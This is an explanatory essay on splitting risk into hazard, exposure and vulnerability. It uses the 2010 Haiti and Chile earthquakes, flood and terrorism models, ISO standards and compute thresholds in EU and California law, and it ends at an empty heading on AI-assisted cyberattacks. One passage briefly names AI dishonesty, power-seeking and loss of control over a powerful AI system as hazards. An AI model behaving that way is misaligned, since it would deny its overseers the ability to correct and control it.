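# Hazard, exposure and vulnerability in AI risk, and what training-compute thresholds can measure

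## The three factors of risk and the compute threshold

Disaster managers and safety engineers treat harm as the combined result of hazard, exposure and vulnerability. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a geological fault or a tank of chlorine. Exposure means the people, property and systems that the hazard can reach. Vulnerability is how likely they are to suffer damage, and how badly. Harm requires all three factors. An earthquake under an empty desert, for example, kills nobody because nobody is exposed to it.

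The same three factors apply to artificial intelligence. The hazard is what a model can do and tends to do, together with the misuse or malfunction that triggers it, and safeguards built into the model lower it. Limits on who may use a model and what it has permission to access lower exposure. Defences in the affected system, such as a patched server or a hospital's working backups, lower vulnerability. To identify the models that need the closest oversight, lawmakers in the European Union and California chose training compute, the amount of arithmetic that went into training. It is a proxy, meaning that regulators measure it in place of something harder to measure. Its usefulness for judging harm depends on which of the three factors it tracks.

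### Two earthquakes in 2010

On 12 January 2010, a magnitude 7.0 earthquake struck Haiti near the capital, Port-au-Prince. On 27 February, a magnitude 8.8 earthquake struck central Chile. The Chilean earthquake released about 500 times as much energy (Lovett, *Why Chile fared better than Haiti*) but killed far fewer people.

The United States Geological Survey's *Report on the 2010 Chilean earthquake and tsunami response* (2011) gives 521 confirmed deaths in Chile, with 56 more people missing and presumed dead in the tsunami. Haiti's toll is disputed. A year after the earthquake there, the Haitian government put the number of dead and missing at 316,000. *Uncovering the 2010 Haiti earthquake death toll*, a discussion paper by Daniell, Khazai and Wenzel (2013), used building damage and burial records to estimate a median of roughly 137,000 deaths, with a lower-bound estimate of 52,000 to 92,000.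 One reason it gives for a figure below the government's is that official damage reports overstated the number of unsafe buildings by about 70 percent, judged against a later survey in which Haitian engineers inspected some 400,000 buildings. A day after the earthquake, Haiti's president, René Préval, had speculated that 30,000 to 50,000 people might have died. The dispute makes little difference to the comparison with Chile, since even 30,000 deaths would be more than fifty times the Chilean total.

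More people were exposed to the earthquake in Chile than to the one in Haiti. *The 02/27/2010 Mw8.8 Chile Earthquake*, a set of USGS teaching slides by Wald, Hayes and Marano, estimates how many people experienced each level of shaking. The slides use intensity, which describes the shaking at a particular place, whereas magnitude describes the size of the earthquake at its source.

| Shaking intensity | People in Chile | People in Haiti |
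|---|---|---|
| IX (violent) | 0 | 2,400,000 |
| VIII (severe) | 5,540,000 | 700,000 |
| VII (very strong) | 7,360,000 | 510,000 |

In total, that is 12.9 million people in Chile and 3.6 million in Haiti. But some 2.4 million people in Haiti were in places that shook violently, and nobody in Chile experienced shaking that strong. According to USGS notes to the slides, the Chilean fault lay deeper beneath the cities, so the shaking there was weaker on average than around Port-au-Prince, although it lasted much longer. Another reason, Northwestern University geophysicist Emile Okal told Lovett, is that giant earthquakes put much of their extra energy into slow vibrations, while faster ones, at about one cycle per second, are best at knocking down walls. Past a certain size, a bigger earthquake affects a larger area but does not necessarily shake any one place harder.

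Haiti and Chile also differed in their buildings. Daniell and colleagues found that collapsing buildings cause nearly all the deaths in earthquakes that kill more than a thousand people and aren't followed by a tsunami, fire or landslide. Haiti had few seismic standards and rarely enforced its building codes. Cinder-block houses, luxury hotels and the headquarters of the UN mission collapsed. Poverty alone does not explain the deaths. Shanty towns, including the vast slum of Cité Soleil, were heavily damaged but had lower casualties, because a single-storey house with a sheet-metal roof is less likely to crush the people inside. Chile had a strict code and enforced it, and Chilean law makes a building's owner liable for ten years for losses caused by ignoring the code during construction. The earthquake there wrecked over 350,000 housing units, but only five of the buildings it wrecked had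 been designed by engineers.

Among people who felt very strong shaking or worse, about 45 per million died in Chile and about 38,000 per million died in Haiti, using the median estimate of 137,000 deaths for Haiti. The gap reflects both stronger shaking and weaker buildings in Haiti, and these totals cannot separate the two. It also understates the difference in how the buildings performed, because the tsunami caused nearly half of Chile's deaths.

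Rescue and recovery also mattered. Fewer than half of the people buried under a collapsed building are still alive two to six hours later, according to research that Daniell and colleagues cite, and Haiti lacked the search teams and the working roads, phones and hospitals needed to save them in time. In Chile, the national electricity grid shut down early in the shaking, which helped limit the number of fires. The local services that coped best in Chile had the authority to act without waiting for the capital. But Chile's response also had failures, and USGS reports that many people died because communications were lost.

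The order of the two disasters reverses when harm is measured in money. Florida International University's *The 2010 Haitian earthquake aftermath* puts total damage at $32.7 billion in Chile and $8.72 billion in Haiti, in 2015 dollars. Chile had more property to lose. So a statement about exposure or vulnerability must specify the type of harm, and sometimes the time of day. The Haitian earthquake struck shortly before 5 p.m., when many people were outdoors, and the Chilean one struck at 3:30 a.m.

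### The UN vocabulary

Disaster agencies have agreed on names for the three factors of risk. An expert working group drew up the list of terms, and the UN General Assembly (2017) endorsed its recommendations in February of that year. The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) publishes the list online as the *Sendai Framework Terminology on Disaster Risk Reduction* (2017).

In the United Nations text, a hazard is a process, phenomenon or human activity that may kill or injure people, damage property, disrupt society and the economy or degrade the environment. The text lists dam failures, factory explosions and industrial pollution as technological hazards, and an AI model could reasonably be classed with them. It excludes armed conflict because other bodies of law govern it. Specialists describe a hazard by its location, intensity, frequency and probability. They distinguish it from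 a "hazardous event", which is the occurrence of a hazard at a given place and time. For example, the fault near Port-au-Prince had been a hazard for centuries before the hazardous event, the earthquake of 12 January 2010.

Exposure is the situation of people, housing, infrastructure, productive capacity and other tangible assets in places prone to a hazard. The simplest measure is a count like the one in the table above. This definition is too narrow for AI because it assumes geography. A model can reach anyone who can open an account and any system it has permission to act on, and some of what it reaches, such as a court's records or the conduct of an election, is not tangible. For AI, exposure has to mean the people, assets and systems that a hazard can reach by any route.

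Vulnerability covers the physical, social, economic and environmental conditions that make a person, community, asset or system more susceptible to a hazard's impacts. Coping capacity is the ability of people, organizations and systems to manage adverse conditions with the skills and resources they have. The UN list has a separate entry for capacity, but UNDRR refers readers of the vulnerability entry to it for the "positive factors", and the two are hard to separate in practice. A spare generator, for example, both increases a hospital's capacity and reduces its vulnerability. It is simplest to treat coping capacity as the part of vulnerability that people can build up, namely their ability to detect, withstand and recover from harm.

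Disaster risk is the loss of life, injury or damage to assets that a community or system could suffer over a set period. The United Nations text defines it as a probabilistic function of hazard, exposure, vulnerability and capacity but gives no formula, so analysts who want to quantify the risk have to choose one.

The split is useful because each factor has its own remedies. Land-use rules that keep people from settling in high-risk zones reduce exposure, while seismic design and immunization reduce vulnerability. The UN lists all three as examples of prevention. For earthquakes, reducing exposure and vulnerability are almost the only options, because nobody can reduce the magnitude. AI is different because developers create the hazard and can change it.

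This thinking began outside the UN. After the Lisbon earthquake of 1755, Jean-Jacques Rousseau wrote to Voltaire that the crowding of the city had added to the toll, which is an argument about exposure. Phil O'Keefe, Ken Westgate and Ben Wisner made the modern case in "Taking the naturalness out of natural disasters", published in *Nature* in 1976. They argued that disasters were becoming more frequent without any change in geology or climate large enough to explain it. The cause, they concluded, had to be the population's growing vulnerability, which came from social and economic conditions that people could change.

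The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, used the three factors in its 2012 special report on extreme events and its 2014 Fifth Assessment Report. In these reports, the risk of climate impacts arises when a climate hazard interacts with the exposure and vulnerability of people and ecosystems. The panel had counted exposure as part of vulnerability in its 2007 assessment, so "vulnerable" may have a broader meaning in climate papers from before 2012 than in later ones.

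### What engineers and managers mean by risk

Engineers who write product-safety standards take their terms from a different document, ISO/IEC Guide 51, last revised in 2014. The guide defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous situation is one in which people, property or the environment are exposed to a hazard. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. With a table saw, the spinning blade is the hazard, a hand near the blade is the hazardous situation, and a severed finger is the harm.

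Guide 51 and the UN terminology agree closely on what a hazard is. Both include exposure, though Guide 51 places it within the hazardous situation and the probability of harm. Guide 51 has no entry for vulnerability, but vulnerability still affects both the probability and the severity of harm. A worker with slow reflexes is more likely to be cut, and a worker with a clotting disorder will suffer more harm from the same cut. An engineer therefore has to consider all three factors to estimate probability and severity properly, whether or not the assessment form lists them.

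ISO 31000, the general standard for risk management in organizations, differs from both. Its 2018 edition defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. The effect can be good or bad, and the objectives are the organization's own. Under this definition, an AI developer can record a late product launch as one risk and an unexpectedly large market as another. It would record a possible injury to a stranger only if avoiding such injuries is one of its objectives, or if the injury threatens another objective. "High risk" therefore means something different in a company's risk register than on a flood map, and two people can argue about AI risk without noticing that they are using different definitions.

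The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines risk in Article 3 as the combination of the probability of an occurrence of harm and the severity of that harm, which is almost the same wording as the engineers' formula in Guide 51. The definition covers harm to anyone, whatever the developer intended. Risk in this sense depends on who is exposed and how well protected they are, so facts about a model alone cannot determine how large it is.

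### Counting training compute

Training a model comes down to a very long series of additions and multiplications on decimal numbers. Each of these is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and training compute is the total number of them. (The similar abbreviation FLOPS, for operations per second, gives the speed of a chip.)

Nobody needs to count the operations one by one. For the usual kind of language model a simple approximation comes close:

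training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of words that make up its training text. The factor of six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Predicting the next token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters based on the error takes roughly twice as many, or four more. In models that use only some of their parameters for each token, only those parameters count.

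Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP).

Compute appeals to regulators because a developer can calculate it in advance, from two numbers it has to settle anyway, and an outsider can roughly check it. Like an earthquake's magnitude, compute is measured at the source, but it comes earlier in the chain of events leading to harm. Magnitude reflects the energy an earthquake released, whereas compute measures what went into a model before anyone knew what the model could do. The figure stays the same when the developer adds a safeguard that takes little compute to train, when a hundred million people sign up to use the model, and when a hospital patches its servers.

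The main thresholds in force are 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. Under the AI Act as the EU adopted it, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" and so to pose systemic risk, though the European Commission can also designate models on other criteria. The provider must notify the Commission, test the model (including by attacking it), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Commission guidelines from 2025 use a lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose. Providers of general-purpose models have lighter duties on documentation and copyright.

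California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning. These developers must publish a transparency report when they release such a model and report critical safety incidents to the state. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, had used the same 10^26 figure.

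The model in the example, at 6 × 10^24 operations, is below both the EU's systemic-risk threshold and California's threshold. Training it on 20 trillion tokens instead of 10 trillion would raise the total to 1.2 × 10^25, and its developer would then be subject to the EU's additional duties but not California's.

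## How the factors combine into an estimate

The simplest way to put a number on risk is to multiply the three factors:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

People made calculations of this kind long before they agreed on names for the factors. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) traces perhaps the earliest use to nineteenth-century forecasts of flood risk on the Thames. The terms were still inconsistent in July 1979, when the Office of the United Nations Disaster Relief Co-ordinator (UNDRO) gathered scientists and planners in Geneva. UNDRO's handbooks multiplied "natural hazard risk" by "damage probability" and called the result vulnerability. E. M. Fournier d'Albe, who worked on earthquakes at UNESCO, instead treated vulnerability as an input, multiplying it by seismic hazard and value and calling the result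 risk.

UNDRO's *Natural disasters and vulnerability analysis* (1980) records the version the experts settled on, which is close to Fournier d'Albe's. Hazard is the probability that a damaging phenomenon occurs in a given area within a given period. Vulnerability is the degree of loss from a phenomenon of a given magnitude, from 0 (no damage) to 1 (total loss). The "elements at risk" are the people, buildings, services and economic activity in the area, which later vocabularies call exposure. Hazard and vulnerability together determine the "specific risk", the expected degree of loss, and multiplying that by the elements at risk gives the risk. David Varnes of the US Geological Survey attended the meeting and used the same scheme for landslides in 1984. *Landslides*, a handbook from the US Transportation Research Board, repeats his definitions.

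### Units and a worked flood

Multiplying hazard, exposure and vulnerability gives a meaningful estimate only if their units are compatible. Hazard is the probability, usually per year, of an event of a stated size. Exposure is the amount that could be harmed, measured in people, houses or euros. Vulnerability is a fraction, and it must refer to the same things as exposure and the same size of event as hazard. If exposure is a number of residents, vulnerability must be the share of residents who would die, not the share of house value lost. If vulnerability is based on the damage from two metres of water, hazard must be the probability of a flood that deep, not of one that only reaches the doorstep.

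Suppose a town has 10,000 homes on a flood plain, each worth 200,000 euros. The chance of a serious flood in any year is 0.01, and such a flood destroys a quarter of the value of the homes it reaches.

0.01 per year × (10,000 × €200,000) × 0.25 = €5 million per year

The exposed property is worth 2 billion euros, and one flood destroys 500 million of it. The flood comes once a century on average, so the expected loss is 5 million a year. This is a long-run average, since the town loses nothing in most years and 500 million in a year with a flood.

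Changing one factor at a time shows how the product behaves:

| Change to the town | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|
| None | €5 million |
| A reservoir upstream halves the flood probability to 0.005 | €2.5 million |
| Half the homes move to higher ground | €2.5 million |
| Raised floors and wiring cut the damage ratio to 0.10 | €2 million |
| Builders add another 10,000 homes | €10 million |
| No homes remain on the flood plain | €0 |

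Halving any factor halves the risk, but the amount saved in euros depends on the other two. Halving the damage ratio saves this town 2.5 million euros a year, while the same building work in a hamlet of 100 such homes would save only 25,000. If any factor is zero, the risk is zero, which is why the earthquake under an empty desert poses none. Analysts should therefore enter zeros with care, because rounding a very small probability down to zero removes the risk from the estimate, however large the loss would be.

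Sometimes one factor cannot be reduced. UNDRO's example is the most violent volcanic eruptions, where vulnerability is practically 1 for anyone and anything in the path, so risk is directly proportional to the hazard. Since nobody can stop the volcano, the only remedy is to keep people out of the zone, permanently or when an eruption threatens. Vulnerability to falling ash can be reduced, because a sloping roof is less likely than a flat one to collapse under it.

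The town and the hamlet both have a 0.01 chance of flooding each year, but the expected annual loss is 5 million euros for the town and 50,000 euros for the hamlet. A rule with a flood-probability threshold would treat them the same, just as a compute threshold treats two models the same if they differ only in exposure and vulnerability. The size of the resulting error depends on how much exposure and vulnerability vary in practice.

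### Many events and many assets

A river can flood a little or a lot, and the houses along it stand at different heights. A single probability and a single damage ratio hide both facts. An annex to the UNDRO report therefore replaces the two numbers with curves:

expected fraction lost = ∫ α(x) p(x) dx

Here x is the magnitude of the event, p(x) is the probability density of that magnitude over the chosen period, and α(x) is the fraction of value that an event of magnitude x destroys. The integral averages the damage over all possible magnitudes, weighted by their probability. A fuller version in the annex also lets the strength of buildings vary at random. There were too few data to estimate that variation, so the annex treats strength as fixed and then divides the smooth damage curve into steps, so that a designer only has to add a few numbers.

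Catastrophe models, the computer programs that insurers and governments use to estimate disaster losses, combine hazard, exposure and vulnerability for thousands of events and millions of buildings, using three sets of data.

An estimate starts with event rates. The standard approach for earthquakes dates from Cornell's work in 1968. The modeller divides a region into zones where earthquakes start, and gives each zone a rate of events per year and a probability distribution for their size. A program then simulates earthquakes and calculates how much the shaking weakens by the time it reaches each site. The modeller also needs an inventory of what stands at each site. HAZUS, free software from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), takes its inventory from the census and other databases. Finally, damage curves convert a depth of water or a strength of shaking into a fraction of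 value lost.

The UNDRO report describes an early example. Insurance modellers had divided the 48 contiguous American states into about 85,000 grid cells of roughly 100 square kilometres each, and distributed 220 million people and 50 million single-family homes among them. They simulated storms and earthquakes across the grid, adjusted the severity for local conditions such as hills and sea walls, and added up the damage. The method gives only order-of-magnitude estimates, according to the report, but the flood results helped to set up a national flood insurance programme.

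The calculation at the centre of such a model is a double sum:

expected annual loss = Σᵢ rᵢ × [ Σⱼ vⱼ × dⱼ(sᵢⱼ) ]

Here i labels an event and j labels an asset. Event i happens rᵢ times per year on average, and asset j has value vⱼ. The severity sᵢⱼ is the intensity of event i at asset j's location, such as the depth of water at a particular house. The damage curve dⱼ converts that severity into the fraction of the asset's value lost. The sum in brackets is the total loss across all assets if event i happens. The outer sum adds these totals, each multiplied by its event's rate. With one event and one kind of house, the expression reduces to the simple product.

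In an example with invented figures, 2,000 of the town's homes are on low ground near the river, 8,000 are a little higher, and floods come in three sizes.

| Flood | Rate per year | Fraction lost, low homes | Fraction lost, higher homes | Loss if it happens | Share of expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0 | €40 million | €1.6 million |
| Large | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.10 | €320 million | €3.2 million |
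| Extreme | 0.001 | 0.80 | 0.50 | €1,120 million | €1.12 million |

The expected loss is now 5.92 million euros a year. The town can also use the detail to decide where to spend money. A low wall that stopped only the small floods would save up to 1.6 million euros a year, all of it in the 2,000 low homes.

The National Research Council judged the American government's natural hazard models to be near the state of the art. The models draw on extensive data, and modellers have checked them against real events. Even so, estimates in mature fields are often uncertain by a factor of three to ten, or more. River gauge records may cover only 50 to 100 years, which is too short to establish the rate of thousand-year floods, so hydrologists also look for geological traces of older floods. Deaths are harder to predict than property damage because there are so few cases. Only about 20 river floods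 in the United States since 1900 had killed ten or more people.

### Two probabilities in ISO 14971

Makers of medical devices split the problem differently. Their risk-management standard, ISO 14971, has an annex with a diagram that separates the probability of harm into two steps, as Outsourced Pharma (2021) explains:

P = P1 × P2

P1 is the probability that a hazardous situation arises, such as a hand near a saw blade. P2 is the probability that the situation leads to harm. MedDeviceGuide's *ISO 14971 Risk Management for Medical Devices* gives the example of a patient who touches an exposed conductor in the rain. If this happens to 1 patient in 10,000 each year, and 1 in 50 of them is seriously injured, multiplying P1 by P2 gives a probability of serious injury of 1 in 500,000 per patient per year.

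P1 covers both the fault in the cable and someone touching it, so it combines hazard with exposure. P2 depends mostly on vulnerability and would be higher for a patient with a weak heart. Better insulation lowers P1, and a device that cuts the current lowers P2.

Practitioners disagree about how useful the split is. In Bills and O'Leary (2023), *Probability of Occurrence*, an online exchange between specialists, O'Leary argues that nobody should ever use P1 and P2 in practice. He notes that the annex is informative, meaning it imposes no requirements, and he regards the diagram as a teaching aid. The diagram does show that P2 is the probability of harm once the hazardous situation has arisen, which may differ a good deal from the probability of harm for people in general. The three-factor product tends to obscure this distinction.

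### Attackers who react

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) adopted a version of the product for terrorism: risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence. Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that an attempted attack succeeds, and consequence is the loss from a successful attack. Exposure has no separate term and mostly falls under consequence.

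Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence" for Risk Analysis of Terrorist Attacks*, objected that the formula does not adjust for correlation between its terms. A terrorist, unlike an earthquake, can study the defences before choosing a target, so the probability of attack depends on vulnerability.

Multiplying average probabilities can underestimate risk when attackers choose times when a target is vulnerable. In an invented example, the guards at a site are alert in half of all weeks, when an attack has a 0.1 chance of success, and careless in the other half, when it has a 0.9 chance. Attackers watch the site and attack only in careless weeks, with probability 0.2 in each. Averaged over all weeks, the probability of an attack is 0.1 and the probability that an attack would succeed is 0.5. Multiplying these averages gives a 0.05 chance of a successful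 attack in a given week. The true chance is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9, or 0.09, which is nearly twice as high.

Errors like this can change the order of priorities as well as the totals. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) gives a hypothetical example in which type B attacks succeed more often than type A for both elite and ordinary attackers. Elite attackers succeed in 50 percent of A attacks and 91 percent of B attacks, and ordinary attackers in 5 and 10 percent. But because elite attackers carried out most of the A attacks and ordinary attackers most of the B attacks, the combined record shows a success rate of 46 percent for A and only 11 percent for B. A defender who relied on the combined record would strengthen the defences against A, which would push attackers towards B and roughly double the success rate within each group.

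An attacker may also react to the risk estimate itself. In another of their examples, the defender's experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood, and the attacker, who knows the ranking, always picks the third. He avoids the top two because the defender will be ready for them, and the bottom two because they probably won't work. The two attacks ranked most likely therefore have no chance of happening.

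Secrecy doesn't solve the problem, because attackers can do their own research. Brown and Cox describe a defender who must protect two targets. An attack on A has a 30 percent chance of success and an attack on B has a 60 percent chance. A successful attack on either would kill a million people if the target were undefended. The defender can protect one target heavily, which cuts the deaths there to 100,000, or both lightly, which cuts them to 200,000 at either. The attacker chooses the target where success looks more likely. If he can find out beforehand whether an attack will work, he changes his plans accordingly. The table gives the expected deaths, calculated from their figures.

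| Defence | Attacker can research neither target | Attacker can research B only | Attacker can research both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A heavily | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 |
| B heavily | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Both lightly | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

Without research, the attacker goes for B, so the defender should protect B. If the attacker can test the plan against B in advance, there is a 40 percent chance that he will find it doesn't work and turn to A, which is undefended. Protecting both targets lightly is then better, even though the defender has the same information in both cases.

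These examples are constructed, so they don't show how often the formula goes wrong in practice. Barry Ezell, a defender of the DHS approach, complained that nobody had shown that methods built on toy problems would scale up to real terrorism. Brown and Cox replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that a single counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. That is logically correct, and the examples refute the claim that the formula reliably ranks defences. But the formula may still give adequate answers where attackers know little or rarely change their plans.

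Flood defences can also increase exposure. The National Research Council says that better protection encourages building on the flood plain, and lists this among the deeper uncertainties of flood analysis. If a levee halves the probability of flooding in the example town and the town then doubles in size, the expected loss returns to 5 million euros a year.

### Scores that only rank

Many organizations have no probabilities, so they multiply scores instead. A committee rates threat and consequence from 1 to 5 each and takes the product as the risk. According to Brown and Cox, DHS required grant applicants to submit "risk matrices", grids that plot threat against consequence. Cox objects that a defender cannot use such scores to work out how best to divide a budget, and that the numbers behind them are subjective and ambiguous.

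Multiplying such scores is also a problem because they are ordinal. They give an order without fixing the distances between steps, so a 4 is more than a 2 but not necessarily twice as much. Suppose each step on both scales stands for a tenfold increase. A threat of 1 means a probability of 1 in 10,000 a year and a threat of 2 means 1 in 1,000, while a consequence of 3 means a loss of 100 million euros and a consequence of 5 means 10 billion. A site with threat 2 and consequence 3 scores 6 and has an expected loss of 100,000 euros a year. A site with threat 1 and consequence 5 scores only 5, so it ranks lower even though its expected loss is 1 million euros a year. Multiplication needs quantities with a true zero and equal units, such as the probabilities and euros in the flood example.

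Cox also points out that risks estimated with the formula cannot simply be added together. For example, if two electricity substations back each other up, losing either one may do little harm, but losing both may black out a city. Adding their separate scores would miss this. The double sum in a catastrophe model has the same weakness if the modeller treats damage to each asset as independent of damage to the others.

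### Keeping the factors without assuming independence

One reply is to define the terms more carefully. In the example of the guards, the error came from using the average chance of success across all weeks. The calculation should use the chance of success in weeks when an attack takes place, which is 0.9. Multiplying that by the 0.1 probability of attack gives the correct answer, 0.09. This is the same conditional step as P2 in the medical standard, and it doesn't require independence. *Critical Asset and Portfolio Risk Analysis* (Ayyub, McGill and Kaminskiy, 2007) derives a formula for natural and human-caused hazards that looks much like the old product but defines each term clearly. It also adds a simple model of how losses at one asset affect others.

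The National Research Council accepts this reply up to a point. Its committee found the breakdown into threat, vulnerability and consequence a suitable way to think about risk, but "not an adequate calculation tool" for terrorism when analysts simply multiply the three. Conditional probabilities can capture dependence between the factors and can still be multiplied. Feedback is harder to capture. If the site manager retrains the guards so that they are always alert, the chance that an attack succeeds falls to 0.1, but the old probability of attack no longer applies because the attackers may give up or go somewhere else.

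To deal with feedback, an analyst has to model the attacker's decision. Cox recommends two-level models, in which the defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence and then picks the defence that leaves the least damage after that response. The three factors survive in such a model:

risk(d) = Σₐ P(a | d) × P(success | a, d) × C(a, d)

Here d is a choice of defences and a is a possible attack. P(a | d) is the probability that the attacker chooses attack a when facing those defences, P(success | a, d) is the probability that the attack works, and C(a, d) is the loss if it does. The model now calculates the probability of attack from the attacker's aims and options, and that probability changes whenever the defences do. Levine (2012) similarly models the attacker's decision, including uncertainty about what the attacker values most, to derive attack probabilities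 for use in an ordinary risk assessment.

Such models still require information about what the attacker knows. Ezell argued that intelligence analysts already account for terrorists' knowledge when they estimate probabilities. Brown and Cox replied that analysts cannot account for knowledge they don't have. Brown and Cox favour robust optimization, which means listing the attack probabilities that fit the available evidence and choosing the defence whose worst expected result is least bad. In the two-target table, protecting B heavily leads to 342,000 expected deaths in the worst case, compared with 144,000 for protecting both targets lightly. A cautious defender would therefore split the money, without having to guess what the attacker can find out.

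AI hazards include both accidents and deliberate misuse. Accidental errors are not aimed at the places where they would do the most damage, so rates and damage curves may be adequate for estimating accident risk. People who misuse models can compare several and pick the one with the weakest safeguards, so the probability of misuse depends on the defences.

### What an average hides

*Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (Ezell, Bennett and colleagues, 2010) calls expected consequences a useful first-order indicator of risk. But an expected value is an average, so very different risks can have the same one. A town that loses 5 million euros every year, and can budget for it, has the same expected annual loss as a town that loses 5 billion once in a thousand years and may never recover.

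In the three-flood table, the small flood adds 1.6 million euros to the expected annual loss and the extreme flood adds 1.12 million, although the extreme flood destroys 28 times as much when it happens. A council that looked only at the expected annual loss would rank the small flood above the extreme one.

Catastrophe models can avoid this because they keep a separate loss figure for each event. The modeller can report the average loss and also how often losses reach a given amount. For the example town, losses of at least 40 million euros occur about 5 times a century, losses of at least 320 million about once a century, and a loss of 1.12 billion about once in a thousand years. An insurer can use those figures to decide how much money to hold in reserve.

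Another remedy is to weight losses by how bad people consider them before averaging. An appendix from the National Academies treats risk as a combination of probability and utility, where utility measures how strongly someone prefers one outcome to another. If the town regards losing half its homes as far more than ten times as bad as losing a twentieth, the calculation can give the larger loss that extra weight. Choosing the weight is a judgement about values, which flood records can't settle. Under either remedy, the rate of the rarest events is still hard to estimate. A thousand-year flood leaves traces in the sediment, but there is no such record for AI catastrophes, so estimates of their rate must rest largely on judgement.

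## Versions of the decomposition made for AI

The three-factor formula appeared in AI safety research in 2021, in a footnote to the appendix of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a machine learning research agenda by Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues. They define risk as the prevalence of a hazard, multiplied by exposure to it and by the damage it does. In their example of a wet floor, a fan dries the floor sooner, a warning sign keeps people off it, and young adults are less vulnerable to a fall than the elderly.

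In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) moved the formula into the main text and applied it to existential risks, which could permanently curtail humanity's potential. They write it as risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability, but call the equation notional and say the multiplication sign "merely indicates interaction". It has no units, so it can't be used to calculate an expected loss, unlike the formula in the flood example. It is meant to show researchers where they can intervene. The operator of a chemical plant, for example, can switch to less dangerous chemicals, build far from towns or give the workers protective clothing. Hendrycks later included the decomposition in a textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024).

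Both papers divide safety research into four areas and match them to the factors. The table follows the 2022 version.

| Research area | What the research tries to do | Factor it reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Help systems withstand attackers and unusual events | Vulnerability |
| Monitoring | Detect misuse, hidden functions and unexpected behaviour | Exposure |
| Alignment | Make models less prone to dishonesty, power-seeking and harmful goals | Hazard |
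| Systemic safety | Improve the surroundings, for example cyber defence and official decision-making | All three |

These papers treat robustness as reducing vulnerability, even though it is a property of the AI system and not of the people it might hurt, because the AI system is often the thing at risk in them. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss self-driving cars that misread stop signs because a sign is tilted, half hidden or shown on an LED display. For the car's designer, the odd sign is a hazard and the car is vulnerable to it, but for a pedestrian the hazard is the car that misreads the sign. Regulators mostly want to protect the pedestrian, so for their purposes a more robust car is a smaller hazard.

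Hendrycks and Mazeika also offer an extended equation, which divides the product by the "ability to cope". They suggest that if people lost control of a powerful AI system, the ability to cope might be zero, which would make the risk infinite. This makes it hard to compare risks. If two catastrophes both leave people unable to cope, both risks are infinite, even if one has a 1 in 10 chance and the other a 1 in a billion chance. Counting coping capacity as part of vulnerability avoids this, because vulnerability then rises only to 1, a total loss, and the risk still depends on how likely the catastrophe is. Some people regard extinction as infinitely bad, but an analyst should state that value judgement openly, not derive it from a division by zero.

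### Versions that leave factors out

Even before these papers, some researchers thought the study of existential risk focused too much on hazards. In *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018) observed that the field usually describes a catastrophe as a single event, such as a supervolcano or a misaligned AI, that leads directly to human extinction. In a later book chapter, Liu and colleagues argue that trying only to prevent hazards is too narrow, because vulnerabilities and exposures within human systems can also contribute to an existential outcome. They consider it unhelpful to concentrate on catastrophes that would kill everyone at once.

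The strength of this argument depends on whether people can limit the damage once a hazard reaches them. They can't in the most violent volcanic eruptions, and someone who expects a hostile superintelligence to be similar has good reason to concentrate on the hazard. With cyberattacks, fraud and faulty medical advice, how much harm they do clearly depends on the victim's condition, and Liu and colleagues' complaint is well founded there.

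Some researchers have begun to collect information on vulnerability separately. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, includes ratings from 1 to 5 of how vulnerable seven types of actor and 14 sectors of the economy are to 24 AI risks. Such scores can rank sectors, but for the reasons given earlier they cannot be multiplied.

*CENTRY* (2026), a framework for continual monitoring of AI systems, takes the opposite approach and looks inside the system. It allocates risk among datasets, hardware and models:

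risk ≈ dataset risk + hardware risk + model risk

None of these components describes who uses the system or what it is connected to. An analyst can add terms for the deployment context, human oversight and external tools, and *CENTRY* presents the basic version as a deliberately restricted first approximation. The sum may help an engineer decide which part of a system to fix. But exposure can't simply be added as another component, because even a dangerous model does no harm if it reaches nobody. Only a product, or an interaction term that works like one, will give that result.

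The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary code that developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter sorts the sources of systemic risk into capabilities, propensities and affordances. Capabilities are what a model can do and propensities are what it tends to do, so both belong to hazard. Affordances are what its circumstances allow it to do, such as the tools it can use. They mostly concern exposure, because a model that can run commands on a company's network reaches more than a model that only returns text. None of the three categories covers vulnerability, the condition of those affected.

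### Estimating the damage from AI-assisted cyberattacks

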